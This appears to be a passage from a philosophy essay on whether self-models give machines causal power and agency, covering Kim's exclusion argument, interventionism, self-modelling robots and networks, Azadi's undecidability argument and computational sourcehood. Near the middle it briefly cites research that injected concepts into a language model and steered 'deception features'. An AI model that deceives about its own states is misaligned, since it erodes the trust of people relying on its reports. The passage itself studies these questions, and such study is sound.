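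Kim thought of causes as producing their effects, such as by pushing things or transferring energy. This makes the fourth claim attractive, because if one push is enough to produce an effect, a second seems to add nothing. Many philosophers instead think a cause makes a difference to whether its effect happens. In the simplest version, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. Kim objected that if a knife had cast no shadow, there would have been no wound either, but the shadow didn't cause the wound.

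Interventionist theories of causation avoid this problem by considering what would happen if someone changed the shadow but left the knife alone. Moving a lamp would change the shadow but not the wound, so the shadow is not a cause. *Mental causation, interventionism, and probabilistic supervenience* (Gebharter and Sekatskaya, 2024) defines this exactly. Relative to a chosen set of variables, C is a direct cause of E if some intervention on C would change E while further interventions held all the other variables fixed. Jennie's desire seems to meet this condition, since convincing her that the peach was poisonous would remove the desire and stop her from eating it.

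Critics reply that nobody can change a desire while holding fixed the brain state it depends on. Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, answers that exclusion arguments are wrong to require holding the brain state fixed. If the desire cannot vary separately from the brain state, an experimenter may let both change.

Gebharter and Sekatskaya develop a stronger objection, which applies even if the set of variables leaves out the brain state. Whatever changes the desire also changes the brain state, which is itself a cause of the movement. The change might therefore have affected the movement through the brain state alone, so it doesn't qualify as an intervention on the desire. This argument doesn't need the second of the four claims. They propose to avoid the objection by supposing that a brain state determines only the probabilities of mental states.

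That proposal does not suit a robot whose self-model is a block of numbers in its memory, because the numbers completely determine what the model represents. But the proposal is also less needed here, because an engineer can overwrite the block and leave the sensors, motors, goal and planning software unchanged. The self-model is one physical component among several, and whether it affects the robot's walk is no more mysterious than whether the battery does.

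The problem returns if someone claims that what the self-model represents, rather than the particular numbers that represent it, has an effect. List and Menzies provide a way to defend this claim in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*. On their account, a property makes a difference to an effect if, in relevantly similar situations, the effect occurs when the property is present and doesn't occur when it is absent. Suppose a pigeon that has learned to peck at all and only red targets pecks at a crimson one. The target's being crimson is sufficient for the peck, but it is the redness that makes a difference, because the pigeon would also have pecked at a scarlet target.

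Similarly, a robot might represent a missing leg in any of several data formats and walk the same way each time. Representing the missing leg then makes a difference to the walk, but the exact numbers stored do not. List and Menzies call this downwards exclusion, because the higher-level cause excludes the lower-level one, the reverse of what Kim expected. It occurs only if the storage details don't matter. If a different format would have changed the robot's walk, both levels make a difference and the exclusion principle is false. Critics respond that downwards exclusion denies that the physical state is a cause, which may conflict with the second claim. Either way, the exclusion argument gives no good reason to think that self-models in machines are powerless.

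### Robots that model their own bodies

To find out whether a particular self-model has effects, an experimenter can change it, hold everything else fixed and see whether the system's behaviour changes. The robots from 2006 that Case cites are a good example. In *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling*, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson built a four-legged robot that had to work out how its own parts fitted together:

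1. The robot made a movement and recorded how its body tilted.
2. Its software generated several candidate models of the body that could explain the recordings.
3. It then selected a movement for which these models made different predictions, so that the result would help to eliminate some of them.
4. After repeating this process, it used the best model to simulate ways of walking, and the robot tried out a promising one.

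When the researchers removed part of a leg, the robot revised its self-model and found a new way to walk. Comparing its behaviour before and after does not isolate the effect of the self-model, because the damage also changed its body. A proper test would give the damaged robot its old self-model and prevent it from learning. Given its design, the robot would then plan a walk for four complete legs. It would move differently than it did before the swap, even though its body, goal and planning software were the same.

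The robot's goal came from its designers, who had the software look for ways to move forward. Suppose the self-model predicts that one sequence of leg movements would take the robot 20 centimetres forward and turn it 5 degrees, while another would take it 4 centimetres forward and turn it 60 degrees. This robot would select the first sequence, but a robot built to turn could use the same self-model and select the second, because the self-model predicts the results of each sequence without ranking them.

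Lipson's group has since made such models easier to learn. In *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (2025), Yuhang Hu, Jiong Lin and Lipson describe robots that use short videos of their own movements to learn how their bodies will move in space. The robots can use these models to plan movements, detect damage and recover from it. Here too, the self-models guided behaviour, but the researchers still chose the robots' tasks.

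### Self-models in neural networks

A self-model can also affect a system during learning and have little effect afterwards. In *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems* (2024), Premakumar and colleagues trained networks to classify images or text and also to predict some of their own internal activations. These networks became simpler than networks trained only to classify, by two measures, one of which was the spread of their connection strengths. A network can make its activations easier to predict by becoming simpler, so the extra task rewards simplicity.

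Adding a self-prediction task to the training changed the resulting network, so self-modelling had an effect. But if the predictions are only an extra output, an engineer can delete that output after training and the network will classify exactly as before. In that case, the self-model shaped the network during training but does not guide its individual decisions. The researchers also chose the task, and the networks became simpler because training penalised errors in self-prediction.

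The most relevant intervention in language models is Lindsey's. Injecting the concept of bread into Claude Opus 4.1 led it to accept the inserted word "bread" as one it had meant to write. The text was the same with and without the injection, so a representation of the system's earlier state can affect a report. Testing whether such representations also guide what the model sets out to do would require a different experiment, such as one that measures which task it goes on to perform.

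Berg and colleagues' experiment with deception features is harder to interpret because it also affected answers to unrelated questions, so it changed more than the model's representation of itself.

### What choosing adds to causing

A thermostat's set point affects when the heater comes on, but the thermostat doesn't choose to heat the room. Wilson and colleagues follow the philosopher Donald Davidson in requiring that an agent's actions come from its beliefs and desires and make sense in light of them. They also require that an observer can trace the actions causally to those states. A self-model could be one of the beliefs, but they treat desires separately. In their maze, the modellers gave the agent its preference for cheese.

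Kenton and colleagues' causal definition of an agent, which the renaming program failed to meet, doesn't mention beliefs or desires. It requires only that a system would adapt if its actions had different effects. To apply it to the mouse on the ice, they distinguish events, such as the mouse's move, from the mechanisms that produce them. In this case there are three events, each with its own mechanism:

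| Event | Mechanism |
|---|---|
| Which way the mouse tries to go | The mouse's policy |
| Where it ends up | How slippery the ice is |
| Whether it finds cheese | Where the experimenter tends to put the cheese |

The experimenter changes one mechanism at a time, lets the mouse learn, and checks whether its policy changes. The mouse originally does best by going right, where the cheese usually is. If it slipped in the wrong direction three-quarters of the time instead of a quarter, it would find the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 by trying to go left. A mouse that learned this would switch to going left, so its policy depends on how often it slips on the ice as well as on where the cheese usually is.

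To find out which of these matters for its own sake, the experimenter can remove the connection between the mouse's position and the cheese. If the mouse is equally likely to find cheese wherever it ends up, it has no reason to adapt to the ice. In the original set-up, the mouse would still respond to where the cheese was even if finding it had no further consequences. The method therefore identifies finding cheese as the goal and reaching a particular place as the means.

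Bongard, Zykov and Lipson's robot also fits this definition. When it lost part of a leg, its motor commands had different effects, and it learned a new way to walk. Its self-model made this adaptation possible, whereas a robot with a fixed walk and no way to learn would have carried on as before. This is good evidence that self-models can contribute to agency. But the robot's designers set its goal of moving forward, so it was not autonomous. A self-model also isn't necessary for agency, because a mouse could learn by trial and error which direction works best.

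### Whether autonomy implies unpredictability

One might look for autonomy in unpredictability instead. Azadi (2025), in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, argues that if a system is autonomous, some questions about its future behaviour are undecidable. This means that no program can answer them correctly for every possible starting state. His definition of autonomy has three conditions:

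1. The system's internal states do not depend only on its immediate input.
2. Its internal logic generates actions that outside stimuli do not fully determine.
3. It can read from its environment and write to it.

Azadi's proof constructs an agent that works as a computer. The agent's internal states match those of a universal Turing machine, which can run any program, and the environment serves as the machine's memory. Deciding whether the agent will ever reach a particular state can then amount to deciding whether an arbitrary program halts, which no program can do in general.

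The three conditions do not guarantee that an agent can do this. A thermostat that turns the heater on at 19 degrees, turns it off at 21 and leaves it unchanged in between arguably meets all three. It reads the temperature and affects it, and its output at 20 degrees depends on its history. If the room has 100 possible temperatures, and the next one depends only on the present temperature and the heater, the room and thermostat together have at most 200 states. They must therefore repeat a state within 200 steps and then go through the same cycle forever. An observer can find out whether they will ever reach a given state by following them for 200 steps.

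Azadi might reply that a thermostat doesn't generate novel behaviour, which he mentions when explaining the second condition. But his proofs also assume that the agent can achieve arbitrary goals, which the statement of his main theorem leaves out. An agent that can achieve any goal can run any program, so the assumption supplies the computing power that leads to undecidability. No robot or animal with finite memory can fully satisfy this assumption, and he acknowledges that his framework often assumes unlimited resources.

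Even if the theorem is correct, it shows only that autonomy implies undecidability. The reconstructed argument would need the converse, that undecidability implies autonomy, and one of Azadi's own examples shows that this is false. Rule 110 updates a row of cells, each on or off, based on each cell's present state and those of its two neighbours. The row can run any program, so some questions about its future are undecidable, but it has no goal, which Azadi's definition of a minimal agent requires.

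He also holds that AI systems cannot have genuine agency, however complex they are. This is hard to reconcile with his proof, since a computer with unlimited memory could satisfy the three conditions and run any program.

Undecidability also doesn't show that any particular decision is open. Either one agent in one starting state will eventually press a certain button or it never will, so either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" is correct, even if nobody knows which. The theorem shows only that no single method gives the right answer for every starting state.

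The machine that showed the limits of self-prediction by contradicting its own predictions has a simpler version that contradicts other people's. Suppose someone enters a prediction of whether the device will light its red lamp or its green one, and it lights the other. Every prediction it receives is wrong. But the device isn't choosing anything, since it doesn't prefer either lamp and wouldn't change its behaviour if the green one set off a fire. Someone who watches the prediction being entered and keeps her own forecast to herself can be right every time.

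Agents can also be predictable. Wilson and colleagues describe a footballer with the ball in front of an open goal. She could kick it in many directions, but she prefers to score, so it is easy to predict that she will shoot. They distinguish her potential empowerment, which measures how much she could affect what happens next, from her actual empowerment, which is smaller because her preferences limit what she will do. Their maze agent is a more extreme case. After consulting the cue, it can produce three distinct results, so its potential empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Because it always goes to the cheese, its actual empowerment is zero. If predictability ruled out choice, having a clear preference would make an agent less able to choose.

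### Being the source of one's actions

In *Free Agency and Determinism* (2023), Marius Krumm and Markus Müller suggest calling a process the computational source of its behaviour if successful prediction typically requires an almost exact representation of the process's relevant features, however long the prediction takes. A predictor then has to reproduce the agent's own decision-making, so there is a sense in which the decision comes from the agent even if physics determines it. Krumm and Müller don't reach a complete formal definition, and they identify several obstacles to one.

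This is an improvement on computational irreducibility, the idea that nobody can learn a process's result much faster than by running it. A process might be slow to predict for reasons that have nothing to do with its organisation. Azadi's formal definition of irreducibility has another problem. It requires

K(P(i) | i) ≥ T(i) − c,

where K is the length of the shortest program that produces the process's output from its input i, T(i) is the number of steps the process takes, and c is a constant. But the process already has a program of fixed length, so K cannot exceed that length by more than a constant, even if the process runs for billions of steps. The inequality therefore fails for processes that run long enough, which are the ones that irreducibility is supposed to describe.

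His version of computational sourcehood requires a predictor to preserve the causal structure of the agent's computation. He adds biological conditions, including that the agent uses energy from its environment to maintain its organisation. These conditions exclude many machines, but he gives embryo development as a clear example of sourcehood. An embryo may be the source of its growth in this sense, but it doesn't choose how to grow.

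Sourcehood isn't necessary for choice either. If a woman has ordered coffee every morning for ten years, her friend can predict that she will order it tomorrow without reproducing anything that happens in her brain. Her order is still a choice if she prefers coffee to tea and would order something else if the café ran out. She can predict her own order with an equally simple self-model. If predicting it required an almost exact representation of her decision-making, as sourcehood demands, neither of them could do it so easily. An accurate but simple self-model is therefore evidence against computational sourcehood for the behaviour it predicts.
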